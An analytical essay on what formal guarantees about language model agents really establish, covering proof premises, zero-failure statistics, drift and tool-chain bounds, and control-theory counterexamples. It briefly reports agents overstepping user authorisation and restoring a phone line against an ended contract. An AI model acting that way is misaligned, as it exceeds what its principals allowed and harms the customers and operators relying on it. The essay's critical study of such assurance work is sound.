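# What mathematical guarantees about language model agents actually guarantee

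## What a proof about an AI agent says and what connects it to the agent

A language model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as tool calls, and sees their results. Companies give such agents access to code, web browsers and customer records, and often let them work for long stretches without a person checking each step. Researchers have tried to make this safer by proving theorems about agents. Some theorems bound how far an agent's behaviour can drift from where it began, some limit the chance of an unsafe act, and some rule out a kind of action. Each theorem is proved for a mathematical model of the agent. It applies to the program a company runs only if that program satisfies the theorem's premises, which are the conditions the proof assumes.

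### How the agent works

A language model receives text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws an end marker. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same request can get different answers.

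The model retains nothing between calls, so any information it uses about earlier steps must be in the context, the full text it receives in a call. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists a history of past turns and their outcomes as a common part of the context. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tool specified in the model's output (such as a search or a payment), appends the result and calls the model again.

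O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, represents this loop mathematically with a set of states, a prompt function and a harness function. The prompt function turns a state into the text that the model receives. The harness function takes a state and the model's reply, and either returns the next state or ends the run. The language model appears only as a map from prompts to replies, which may be random.

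Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, counts six components in a deployed agent: the model with its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and an environment that includes the users. A change to any of them may change what the agent does. So a guarantee proved for one version of the prompt doesn't strictly cover the agent after the prompt is edited, until someone checks that the proof's premises still hold.

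### From the model to the deployed system

Every guarantee has the form "if the premises hold, then the property holds". One of Huang's cases shows how much such a guarantee can assume. In a recorded customer-service test, an agent reads that the contract on a phone line has ended, restores the line anyway, and gets a passing score. A gate, software that inspects each proposed tool call before executing it, can prevent this. One can then prove that the agent never restores a line after a record has shown an ended contract, provided that every relevant call passes through the gate and that the state the gate checks is still current when the call executes. But the phone company cares about contracts that have actually ended, so it also needs the premise that its records are available and up to date, which no analysis of the gate can establish.

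*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes this gap in general terms. An abstract guarantee is a property of a mathematical model together with the material that went into it, such as training data or calibration logs. An operational guarantee is a statement about the real system in its real surroundings, and it must be possible for an observation to prove it false. The paper connects the two with a rule that if the model has the abstract guarantee, and the rule's premises are true of this model paired with this system, then the system has the operational guarantee. If a premise is false, the agent may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to.

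Their example of a premise that affects everything is "no distribution shift", which means that the data the running system produces follow the same probability distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model. A test for shift can show that this premise is false. If it is, the error bounds that a monitor derived from the calibration data are no longer reliable.

Impossibility theorems also depend on assumptions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. The proof assumes that the agent's computer has unlimited memory and running time. If the context, the values and the running time all have finite limits, the question becomes decidable. However, it is still PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists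 expect no efficient algorithm for such problems, so prediction becomes less practical than "decidable" suggests.

### What engineers leave unstated

Li and colleagues also surveyed how researchers state their premises in work on cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and robots in which software controls something physical. Control engineers have been proving theorems about these systems for much longer than researchers have about language model agents. The survey extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the labels.

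More than half of the assumption labels (53.8%) concerned modelling, meaning how researchers simplified the system and how far they trusted the simplification. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and perception premises appeared less often in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance. This is odd, because a car's failure to see an obstacle is a standard way for a safety proof to become irrelevant. Premises about neural networks were rare, even in papers whose systems contained one. Many safety claims also held only for certain starting conditions. The survey does include a safety result with an explicit premise about sensing, in which Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay assume that no more than a set number of sensor readings go missing in any window of a given length, a condition an operator can check against a log.

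The survey's counts cover only what is written in the papers. An engineer may have tested a sensor thoroughly but had no space to mention it, and Li and colleagues concede that their broad "abstraction" label may include premises that belonged under narrower ones. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to apply these methods to language model agents, where a neural network makes the decisions and gets nearly all its information about its surroundings as text from a tool.

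### Four defects

A guarantee can have defects other than a false premise, and distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies.

A proof is wrong when its conclusion does not follow from its premises. This can result from mistakes in algebra or bugs in the programs that carry out a calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in the standard Java libraries that contained a bug for nine years before anyone noticed, because it affected only very large lists. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, now remove most of this risk.

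A vacuous guarantee is true but rules out nothing of interest. For example, a drift score defined to run from 0 to 1 will never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. Franco and Gershenson give a subtler example. For one type of agent, they prove that the set of unsafe inputs is decidable under any limit on input length, because a finite set fits in a table. They then prove that no algorithm can produce those tables from the length limit, so a safety team learns nothing from the result about whether a particular input is unsafe. Li and colleagues excluded premises such as "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey to avoid this kind of emptiness.

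Estimation error comes from having too little data to fit a model of the right form, whereas misspecification means that the model has the wrong form. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) describes misspecification as data following a different distribution from the one the model implies. Suppose that an agent goes wrong with probability 0.1% at each of its first 50 steps and 1% at each later step, as its context fills up. An analyst who has records only of 50-step runs, and who assumes a constant rate, wants to predict how many 200-step runs will go wrong. With a few records, the estimate of the 0.1% rate will be rough. With a million, it will be very accurate, and the analyst will predict that about 18% of the long runs go wrong. The true figure is about 79%, and more 50-step records would not correct the prediction, because the rate rises only after step 50.

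Every model is misspecified to some degree, often harmlessly. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) proves that some departures from the assumed model leave the resulting decision with practically no bias. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough about the features that matter for the question, rather than correct. Their example of an inadequate model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. More precise figures for the reactions already in the model would not have helped.

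### Four premises that recur

Two events are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. Two agents reviewing the same contract are independent if each is just as likely to miss a clause whether or not the other misses it.

Stationarity means that the probabilities governing a process do not change over time. An agent's error rate on refund requests is stationary if it stays the same from January to March, even when the model or the customers change.

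Data are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so test cases and later cases could swap places. This premise would be plausible if someone shuffled an agent's test tickets together with next month's real ones, and the tickets and results gave no clue which were which. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

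The Markov property means that the future depends only on the present state as the model describes it, not on the path that led there. A flight-booking agent in the state "awaiting confirmation" has the property if its chance of booking is the same whether the customer has just arrived or has already refused twice.

Papers on agents often assert this property in passing. *ComplexMCP* (2026), which presents a test environment for agents with many tools, states that the next action depends only on the current observation and the agent's internal state. The significance of this claim depends on what the internal state contains. If it contains the whole context, the claim is close to automatic but of little use for statistics, since hardly any context occurs twice. A short label such as "awaiting confirmation" recurs often enough for its occurrences to be counted, but it may omit something that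 alters the agent's next move. Koohestani, Li and colleagues use short labels in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (2025). They show how an agent with limited memory yields a finite model, from which one can compute, for instance, the probability that it books a flight before the customer has confirmed. They note that this requires that no information outside the intended memory influence the agent's decisions, and that the labels preserve every distinction relevant to the property being checked. They also warn that tools can change over time, which changes the probabilities.

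### Three hundred clean trials

If test trials are independent, a record without failures gives a statistical upper bound on an agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent passes 300 such trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, and in that sense the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. For n trials without a failure and confidence c, the bound is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). The bound applies only to the conditions the trials were drawn from. For this reason, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires evidence about failure probabilities to refer to a stated distribution of operating conditions.

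Now suppose that the agent either always succeeds or always fails on any given prompt, and that the testers ran each of 10 prompts 30 times. The last 29 runs of each prompt had to match the first, so there are only 10 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The test log shows 300 runs and no failures in both cases. Even the 26% assumes that the testers drew the 10 prompts at random from those that users will send. If they picked prompts that came to mind, the formula doesn't bound the failure rate for users.

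Real agents lie between these extremes. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for reasoning and tools. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. When it is 0, repeating a question is as informative as asking a new one, and when it is 1, repeats add nothing. The values on GAIA ran from 0.304 to 0.774. By their variance formula, 10 prompts with 30 runs each estimate the average success rate about as well as 31 independent trials at the lowest correlation and 13 at the highest. These correlations concern correct answers, so they can't be used to correct a bound on rare dangerous acts, but they do suggest that the 300 runs shouldn't be counted as 300 independent trials. Mustahsan and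 colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget on more questions rather than more repeats. If the variation between questions is five times that within them, 100 questions run 4 times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions run 40 times each.

Different questions can also be related, such as when several ask about the same passage of text. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on popular tests the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a few results of zero or nearly zero published by AI companies. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's denominator counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a report on Google's Gemini the number of attempts per challenge varied from 5 to 30. None of these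 counts can serve as n in the formula. The audit covered only one early document per developer, so it does not show how common such counts are.

### The risk that the argument is unsound

For very small risks nobody can run enough trials, and a theorem or a calculation has to carry the whole claim. Ord and colleagues point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has given only the chance *if its argument is sound*. The total is:

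total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × probability that it is sound) + (risk if it is not × probability that it is not)

Suppose a proof bounds a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a premise is false, in which case the risk is 10%. The case where the premises are true contributes just under one in a million to the total risk. The case where one is false contributes 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, so the total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the proved figure. Tightening the proved bound to one in a billion would lower the total by only about a tenth of one percent, but halving the chance of a false premise would halve it. This is why premises should be tested against data from the running system, especially when a proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings.

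The 1% figure is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny of the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss an influential analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so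 the reassuring conclusion stood despite the flaw.

That outcome bears on the weakest part of the formula, the risk if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to give this risk for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, their main case. The 10% in the example above is also an assumption. A slightly non-Markov agent may be harmless, and if the risk given a false premise were 0.1%, the total would drop to about one in 90,000, which is still about eleven times the proved figure.

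Doubt about an argument could raise or lower a proved risk of 30%, but it tends to raise a proved risk of one in a billion, because practically any other value is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out everything, since no argument is beyond doubt. Ord and colleagues answer that the doubt can become acceptably small relative to the stakes, and that independent arguments are one way to reduce it. If two guarantees each have a 1% chance of resting on a false premise, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If both assume that the agent's error rate is stationary, a single model update can make both fail, and the chance stays near 1%.

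## Bounds on behavioural drift that assume how drift moves

An agent may follow its instructions less closely as a long session goes on. A customer-support agent might grow casual, invent product features or reveal things it should withhold. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, calls this behavioural drift and proves a bound on it. The proof starts from an equation for how drift changes over time, so its main premise is that drift in real agents follows that equation with fixed constants.

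### The drift score

Bhardwaj defines a contract as a list of rules that software checks at every turn of a session. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as one against revealing personal data. It may break a soft rule, such as one about professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of turns. In the experiments, the software handles recovery by prompting the model again with a correction.

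The drift score D is a weighted average of two numbers:

D = w₁ × (share of rules broken this turn) + w₂ × (distance between recent and reference actions)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The reference distribution comes from a calibration session in which the agent complied. The weights add up to 1, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives defaults of 0.6 and 0.4. The distance serves as an early warning, since an agent's mix of actions may shift before it breaks any rule.

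### The equation

Bhardwaj models drift as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard description of something that random jolts push around while a steady force pulls it back:

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up by itself, for instance because instructions get lost in a growing context. The contract reduces drift at the rate γD, which increases as drift grows, and γ is the recovery rate. W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the random changes in drift.

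The long-run mean follows from averaging over many sessions. The jolts cancel, so mean drift changes at the rate α − γ × (mean drift), and it stops changing when it reaches α/γ. For the variance, take the squared distance of D from α/γ. On average the pull shrinks it at a rate of 2γ times its size, while the jolts add σ² per unit of time. These balance at σ²/2γ. The long-run distribution is normal, which gives a bound on large excursions:

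P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

Suppose that α = 0.02 per turn, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05. The long-run mean is then 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. The bound on the chance that D exceeds 0.3 (η = 0.2) is exp(−3.2), or about 4%, while the exact normal probability is about 0.6%. These constants also put about 10% of the probability below zero, although D can't be negative. Bhardwaj acknowledges this simplification and considers it harmless when the standard deviation is small compared with the mean, which it isn't here.

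If α triples during the session, perhaps because a tool has started to return long, contradictory documents, the long-run mean rises to 0.3 and the chance of finding D above 0.3 rises to about one half. Mean drift gets halfway to its new level in three and a half turns. The 4% figure followed correctly from the old α, but an operator who still relies on it badly underestimates the chance that D is above 0.3.

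### Choosing a recovery rate

The theorem also includes a design rule. An operator picks a maximum tolerable drift M and an acceptable chance ε of exceeding it, then chooses γ as the larger root of

M²γ² − (2αM + σ² ln(1/ε))γ + α² = 0

With M = 0.3 and ε = exp(−3.2), the constants above give back γ = 0.2, as they should.

For low noise, Bhardwaj offers a shortcut, γ ≳ α/M + σ√(2 ln(1/ε))/(2M). It doesn't follow from the quadratic. Expanding the larger root for small σ gives a different second term:

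γ ≈ α/M + σ√(α ln(1/ε)/M³)

The mistake is visible from the units. The constants α and γ are rates per unit of time, but σ is per square root of time, so the published second term can't be added to the first. The shortcut's answer therefore depends on the unit of time. For the example agent, it gives 0.28 per turn if the unit is one turn, and the equivalent of 0.13 per turn if the unit is a block of ten. The correct value is 0.2. At 0.13, the bound on the probability that D exceeds 0.3 is 30%, not 4%. The corrected shortcut gives 0.14, which isn't safe either, because the noise is too large for the shortcut here, so operators should solve the quadratic instead.

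### A bound that holds by definition

Bhardwaj concludes from the theorem that γ should exceed α, because mean drift then stays below 1. But the drift score D can't exceed 1 by definition, so this criterion guarantees nothing. It is more useful as a check on the equation, because if α were larger than γ, the equation would predict a mean above 1, which is impossible.

A long-run mean of α/γ = 0.1 would be informative only to someone who knows α and γ and has reason to think they will stay the same, because the theorem does not allow for changes in them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, lists a quantitative robustness theorem for these contracts as an open problem, though control engineers have long had such results for machines.

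### Twelve turns of financial advice

Bhardwaj tested the prediction on four models with ten financial-advice tasks. Each model had 30 sessions under a contract and 30 without one, all of 12 turns, and another language model judged compliance with 12 rules at every turn. The sessions under a contract gave these results:

| Model | Mean drift | Highest drift in a turn | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
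| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% |

Bhardwaj interprets the results to mean that drift stayed bounded, below an alert threshold fixed in advance, and that the equation captures the qualitative pattern. The fitted curves accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation (R² values of 0.49 to 0.75). Drift did stay low in these sessions, but that doesn't show that it moved as the equation requires.

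GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose, reaching 0.169 at turn 12. The session mean was 0.109, so the last four turns must have averaged about 0.16, which means most of the rise came right after turn 8. The equation can't produce this pattern with fixed constants. Mean drift should move fastest at the start, when it is furthest from its long-run level, and then slow down. Jolts could produce a late rise in one session, but they should largely cancel out across 30 sessions.

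The R² values are inconclusive, because a straight line fitted to eight turns at one level followed by four at a higher level has an R² of 0.67. The equation gives a straight line when γ is zero and the contract exerts no pull.

The counts of soft violations also suggest that something changed during the sessions. At a constant rate, doubling the session length would double the count. GPT-5.2 went from 6.07 violations per session in an earlier six-turn experiment to 15.70 in the 12-turn one, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly tripled, from 6.50 to 18.63. Only Llama stayed close to a constant rate, with 5.23 and 9.80. Bhardwaj nevertheless describes the growth with session length as approximately linear, consistent with a constant rate.

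Bhardwaj warns that the tail bound applies only once drift has settled into its long-run distribution, and that it is too optimistic for short sessions with weak recovery. That could explain drift that was still rising at turn 12, but not a rise that began only after turn 8. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that reference distributions become outdated as an agent's tasks change, and that by default the software only reports soft violations and leaves correction to the operator. It is unclear what would produce γ under that default.

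### What the experiments measured

The paper defines D in two ways. When it defines the score, D combines broken rules with the distance between action distributions, but when it introduces the equation, D is the distance alone. The experiments therefore report a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

The published figures suggest that the gap is wider still. In the six-turn experiment, the reported mean drift for each of the seven models is within 0.001 of the average of its shortfalls in hard and soft compliance. Mistral Large 3, for example, fell short by 0.118 on hard rules and 0.190 on soft ones, and the average of the two, 0.154, is exactly its reported drift. The action distance, the only part of the measure that appears in the theorem's definition, therefore appears to add nothing to the reported drift.

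This also explains the value of 0.083. The violation counts imply that six of the 12 rules were soft. Breaking one rule in 12 gives a score of 0.083, and breaking two gives 0.167, so GPT-5.2 apparently broke about one soft rule per turn for eight turns and then about two per turn. An equation built on continuous small shocks is a poor model of a score that moves in steps of a twelfth, though it would be a better one with hundreds of rules.

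The most direct evidence on γ comes from an ablation in which Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract. Four models each ran 30 six-turn sessions under five versions of the contract, one of them without recovery. If γ represents re-prompting, removing recovery should increase drift. Mean drift was the same to three decimals with and without recovery: 0.084 for GPT-5.2, 0.121 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.056 for Llama and 0.153 for Mistral.

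Bhardwaj explains that drift is computed from raw actions, so whether the software enforces the rules doesn't affect the computation. But if re-prompting worked, it should have changed the actions. The software may instead have scored each turn before correcting it. That matches the description of the software but conflicts with the experimental protocol, in which the corrected reply counts. If turns were scored before correction, recovery could lower the score only by improving later turns, and the figures show no such improvement.

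Bhardwaj states that each of the five versions ran its own sessions, yet drift was identical in all five. This is suspicious because separately sampled sessions would hardly ever match so closely. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues report finding "an incorrect divergence term in a drift computation" that had produced wrong numbers, but do not say whether it affected the earlier results.

Removing recovery lowered the paper's overall reliability index by 0.199 to 0.215. But the index includes a recovery term, and the sequel gives the corresponding term a default weight of 0.20, so losing that term may account for nearly all of the drop.

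The sessions without a contract can't supply the missing comparison. Bhardwaj had predicted that their drift would keep growing and that the gap between the two groups would widen, but gave them no drift score, arguing that drift has no meaning without a contract to measure it against. When the rule checker was run on their transcripts afterwards, it found 0.03 soft violations per 12-turn session for GPT-5.2, compared with 15.70 under the contract. Bhardwaj takes this to show that contracts make hidden violations visible. The sequel more cautiously attributes the near-zero baseline to the lack of any mechanism for reporting violations. Either way, nobody has measured α, the rate at which drift builds up when nothing corrects it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that any claim to have stabilised a model needs such a baseline first.

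Bhardwaj and colleagues now describe the drift dynamics as "carried, not tested": the sequel restates the theorem, but none of its experiments estimates α, γ or σ. (The sequel is mainly about a different theorem from the first paper, on chains of agents, which assumes independence.)

### A bound for chains of tool calls

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, make a weaker assumption about how drift moves. They study how errors add up when an agent makes T tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1, which combines the facts it gets wrong or omits with its distance in meaning from a reference answer, and they bound the total of these scores over the T calls.

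Their central premise is that the influence of any one response fades. If two runs are identical until one response differs, the difference between their later distortion scores must shrink at least as fast as (βB)^k, where k is the number of further calls, β is the share of influence that survives each step, and B is the largest number of later queries that one response feeds directly. The product βB must be below 1. Fan and colleagues also use a constant α, at most 1, to measure how sensitive later responses are. This α is unrelated to Bhardwaj's drift rate, and the calculations below set it to 1.

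The proof follows a running forecast of the final total. After each call, an observer who knows everything so far updates the forecast. The sequence of forecasts is a martingale, which means that the expected next forecast equals the current one. A new response can shift the forecast by at most 1 through its own distortion and by at most 1/(1 − βB) through its effect on later responses. Let c be the sum of these two limits. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales with limited steps, then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

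total distortion < expected total + c√(2T ln(1/η))

So deviations from the expected total are of order √T. Unlike Bhardwaj's theorem, this one doesn't need a constant error rate, because the expected total may grow unevenly.

T scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than T, so the result is vacuous as a way of ruling out exponential growth of errors, which is how Fan and colleagues present it. In the extended abstract, they identify the concentration around the mean as the substantive guarantee. This guarantees only predictability, and an agent that got everything wrong at every step would satisfy it perfectly.

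The constants also make the bound too loose to be useful for short chains. For a single chain with β = 0.7, the setting in most of the experiments, c is 4.33. At 95% confidence, the allowed deviation is about 10.6√T, or 33.5 after ten calls, although the total distortion can't exceed 10. With an average distortion of 0.5 per call, which is roughly what the experiments found, the bound drops below the trivial ceiling of T only after about 450 calls, and the longest chains in the experiments had 60.

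Fan and colleagues tested three small open models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with tools that returned stored answers. Over ten calls and 50 chains per model, the mean totals were 5.26, 4.92 and 5.33. Growth was close to linear, with totals between 30 and 32 over 60 calls. The limits plotted against these totals are much tighter than the theorem's, because they replace a variance factor of 18.8 with one of about 1.1, calculated from the assumed decay. The theorem doesn't prove these tighter limits, but fewer than 7% of chains exceeded them in any set of experiments, which is useful evidence about these chains. Fan and colleagues recommend the worst-case constant for safety-critical uses. The paper reports a tighter limit of 8.83 for Mistral-7B after ten calls, but its printed formula gives about 12.5.

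The experiments give little support to the premise of fading influence, because Fan and colleagues built it into them. Their program made each new query depend on earlier ones with probability β, which they set to 0.7. When they estimated β from the correlations between distortion scores, they got 0.68 to 0.71. Their advice to check the agent against authoritative sources about every nine calls also comes from the chosen 0.7, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

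In deployed agents, the influence of an early call may not fade. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file on its second call in half of all sessions, and works from that file for the rest of the session, the number of calls using the wrong file in a session of T calls will be near either zero or T. Both are about T/2 from the mean, so no √T bound on deviations from the mean can hold.

Two other results show how much depends on the scoring. Moving all the weight from exact facts to similarity of meaning cut Mistral's total over 30 calls from 27.06 to 5.07. Fan and colleagues list this among the ways to reduce distortion, but it mostly changes how distortion is measured, because the strict version penalises a paraphrase even when the meaning is intact. When they raised the noise in tool outputs from 0 to 0.2, Mistral's total went from 15.89 to 15.96. They interpret this as robustness, but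 it could equally mean that the score is barely sensitive to corrupted data and would be poor at detecting it.

### Data that could refute the models

Longer sessions are needed to tell whether drift levels off. If γ were 0.05 per turn, mean drift would cover only 45% of the distance to its long-run level in 12 turns, and its curve would look much like one that never levels off. Sessions of 100 turns would be long enough to distinguish the two.

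Bhardwaj's equation also predicts how drift changes between consecutive turns, which can be checked with turn-by-turn scores. Plotting the next turn's drift against the current turn's should give points scattered around a straight line with slope e^(−γ), or 0.82 in the earlier example. The line should be the same early and late in a session, and the residuals should show no pattern. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) proves a similar bound for multi-agent systems from a one-sided condition, which limits the average next error without fixing its whole distribution. It proposes the same kind of regression to test the matching lower condition. A stricter test of Bhardwaj's equation is to fit it to the first eight turns and forecast the rest. For GPT-5.2, the forecast would have been about 0.083, and the actual average was about twice that.

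Such a regression has to treat tasks separately. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overstep what a user has authorised, ran each task four times. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks, whereas Bhardwaj's σ represents randomness within a session. Pooling tasks with different long-run levels makes drift look more persistent than it is in any of them, so the estimate of γ is too low.

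The most informative experiment would deliberately vary the recovery rate, γ. Researchers could randomly assign sessions to no correction, one retry or several, and score them all the same way. Doubling γ should halve the long-run mean. With no correction and nothing else reducing drift, it should rise by α every turn until it nears its ceiling. Researchers could also disturb a session and measure how long the drift score takes to recover. Bhardwaj has already run 720 sessions with an adversarial prompt at turn 3, but reported hard compliance only up to turn 6, which leaves only three turns after the prompt to observe recovery.

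The matching experiment for the martingale bound is to replay an agent from a saved point with one response altered and compare the later distortion scores. If the differences persist, the premise is false for that agent. If they fade, the result is consistent with the premise but can't prove it, because the limit has to hold for every possible response. Such replays are easy with stored tool answers and harder with live tools. *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a poster by Fan and colleagues, lists tests on live tools as future work, including failed calls, outdated documents and conditions that change over time.

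## What control engineers learned about proofs on inexact models

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating up or down in response. This is feedback, in which a controller chooses each action using measurements of its earlier actions' effects. A language model agent also works by feedback. Engineers call the thing being controlled, such as a room or an aircraft, the plant. They design the controller from a model of the plant, usually a few differential equations. Control theory has two well-known cases in which a guarantee correctly proved for a model did not hold for a plant that differed slightly from it.

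### Lyapunov functions

Here, a system is stable if it returns to its target state after a disturbance. To prove this without solving the system's equations, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves.

Let x be the deviation from the target and u the control action, and suppose that dx/dt = x + u. Without control, any deviation grows. If the controller sets u = −2x, then dx/dt = −x. Taking V = x² gives

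dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x² = −2V

so V shrinks exponentially and the deviation vanishes, however large it was at the start.

Suppose the actuator wears out and delivers only 40% of the commanded action. Then dx/dt = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, and V grows. The algebra above is still correct, but it describes a plant whose actuator delivers the full commanded action. This controller tolerates any actuator strength above 50%, a tolerance engineers call its gain margin.

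There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a language model to propose the function's form and an optimiser to fit the coefficients. This makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't make the equations describe the plant more accurately.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s, engineers could compute the controller that minimises a weighted total of squared deviation and control effort. If this controller measures every variable in the plant's state, the system stays stable when the actuator's strength is multiplied by any number above one half. The controller u = −2x is the limiting case in which deviation has almost no weight compared with effort, and it keeps the system stable only when the multiplier is above one half.

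Sensors usually measure only some of the variables, and with noise. The controller then needs a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and keeps correcting the copy with the measurements. The controller and filter together, called an LQG regulator, are optimal for the model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they have no guaranteed margins.

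Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w is random disturbance of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and q is the weight on deviations. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real actuator is m times as strong as the modelled one, the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 1, the actuator may be at most 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. The limit is 0.67% with q = σ = 100 and just under 0.01% with q = σ = 10,000. Each of these controllers is optimal for its model, and raising q and σ can make the tolerance arbitrarily small.

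The trouble comes from the filter, which predicts the plant's motion using the modelled actuator strength. When the real actuator pushes harder, the filter wrongly counts the extra motion as a change in the state. Doyle also pointed out that engineers had often put less weight on control effort, or assumed more driving noise, as informal ways to make a design less sensitive. In this example, both changes make the design more fragile. The practical advice was to test each design's margins separately.

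Like the regulator with a filter, an agent that infers the state of a customer's account from tool output works from an estimate. Doyle's formula doesn't apply to the agent, but a tolerance proved assuming the agent knows the true state may disappear when it has only an estimate.

### Adaptive controllers and the dynamics left out

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, so it can handle a plant whose constants nobody knows. In the late 1970s, several groups proved such controllers stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested them on plants that broke one premise of the proofs, about how quickly the plant responds to fast inputs.

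In the main example, the modelled plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u. The controller should make it imitate a reference system, dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. It sets u = kᵣr + kᵧy and adjusts both gains according to the error e = y − yₘ:

dkᵣ/dt = −re
dkᵧ/dt = −ye

The ideal gains are kᵣ = 1.5 and kᵧ = −1. If a and b are the distances of the two gains from these values, then de/dt = −3e + 2(ar + by), and the function V = e²/2 + a² + b² satisfies

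dV/dt = −3e²

V never rises, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit.

Rohrs and colleagues then simulated a plant with an additional fast lag. In transfer-function notation, where s stands for differentiation, the plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor has almost no effect on slow signals, but at 16.1 radians per second the controlled plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. When the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the output and the gains grew steadily until the loop began to amplify its own signal, and the system became violently unstable within 20 seconds. A command of 0.3 + 2 sin 8t caused no instability.

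A designer can avoid sending fast commands but can't prevent disturbances. With a constant command and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t added to the measured output, the output seemed to settle while kᵧ kept drifting, until the system became unstable.

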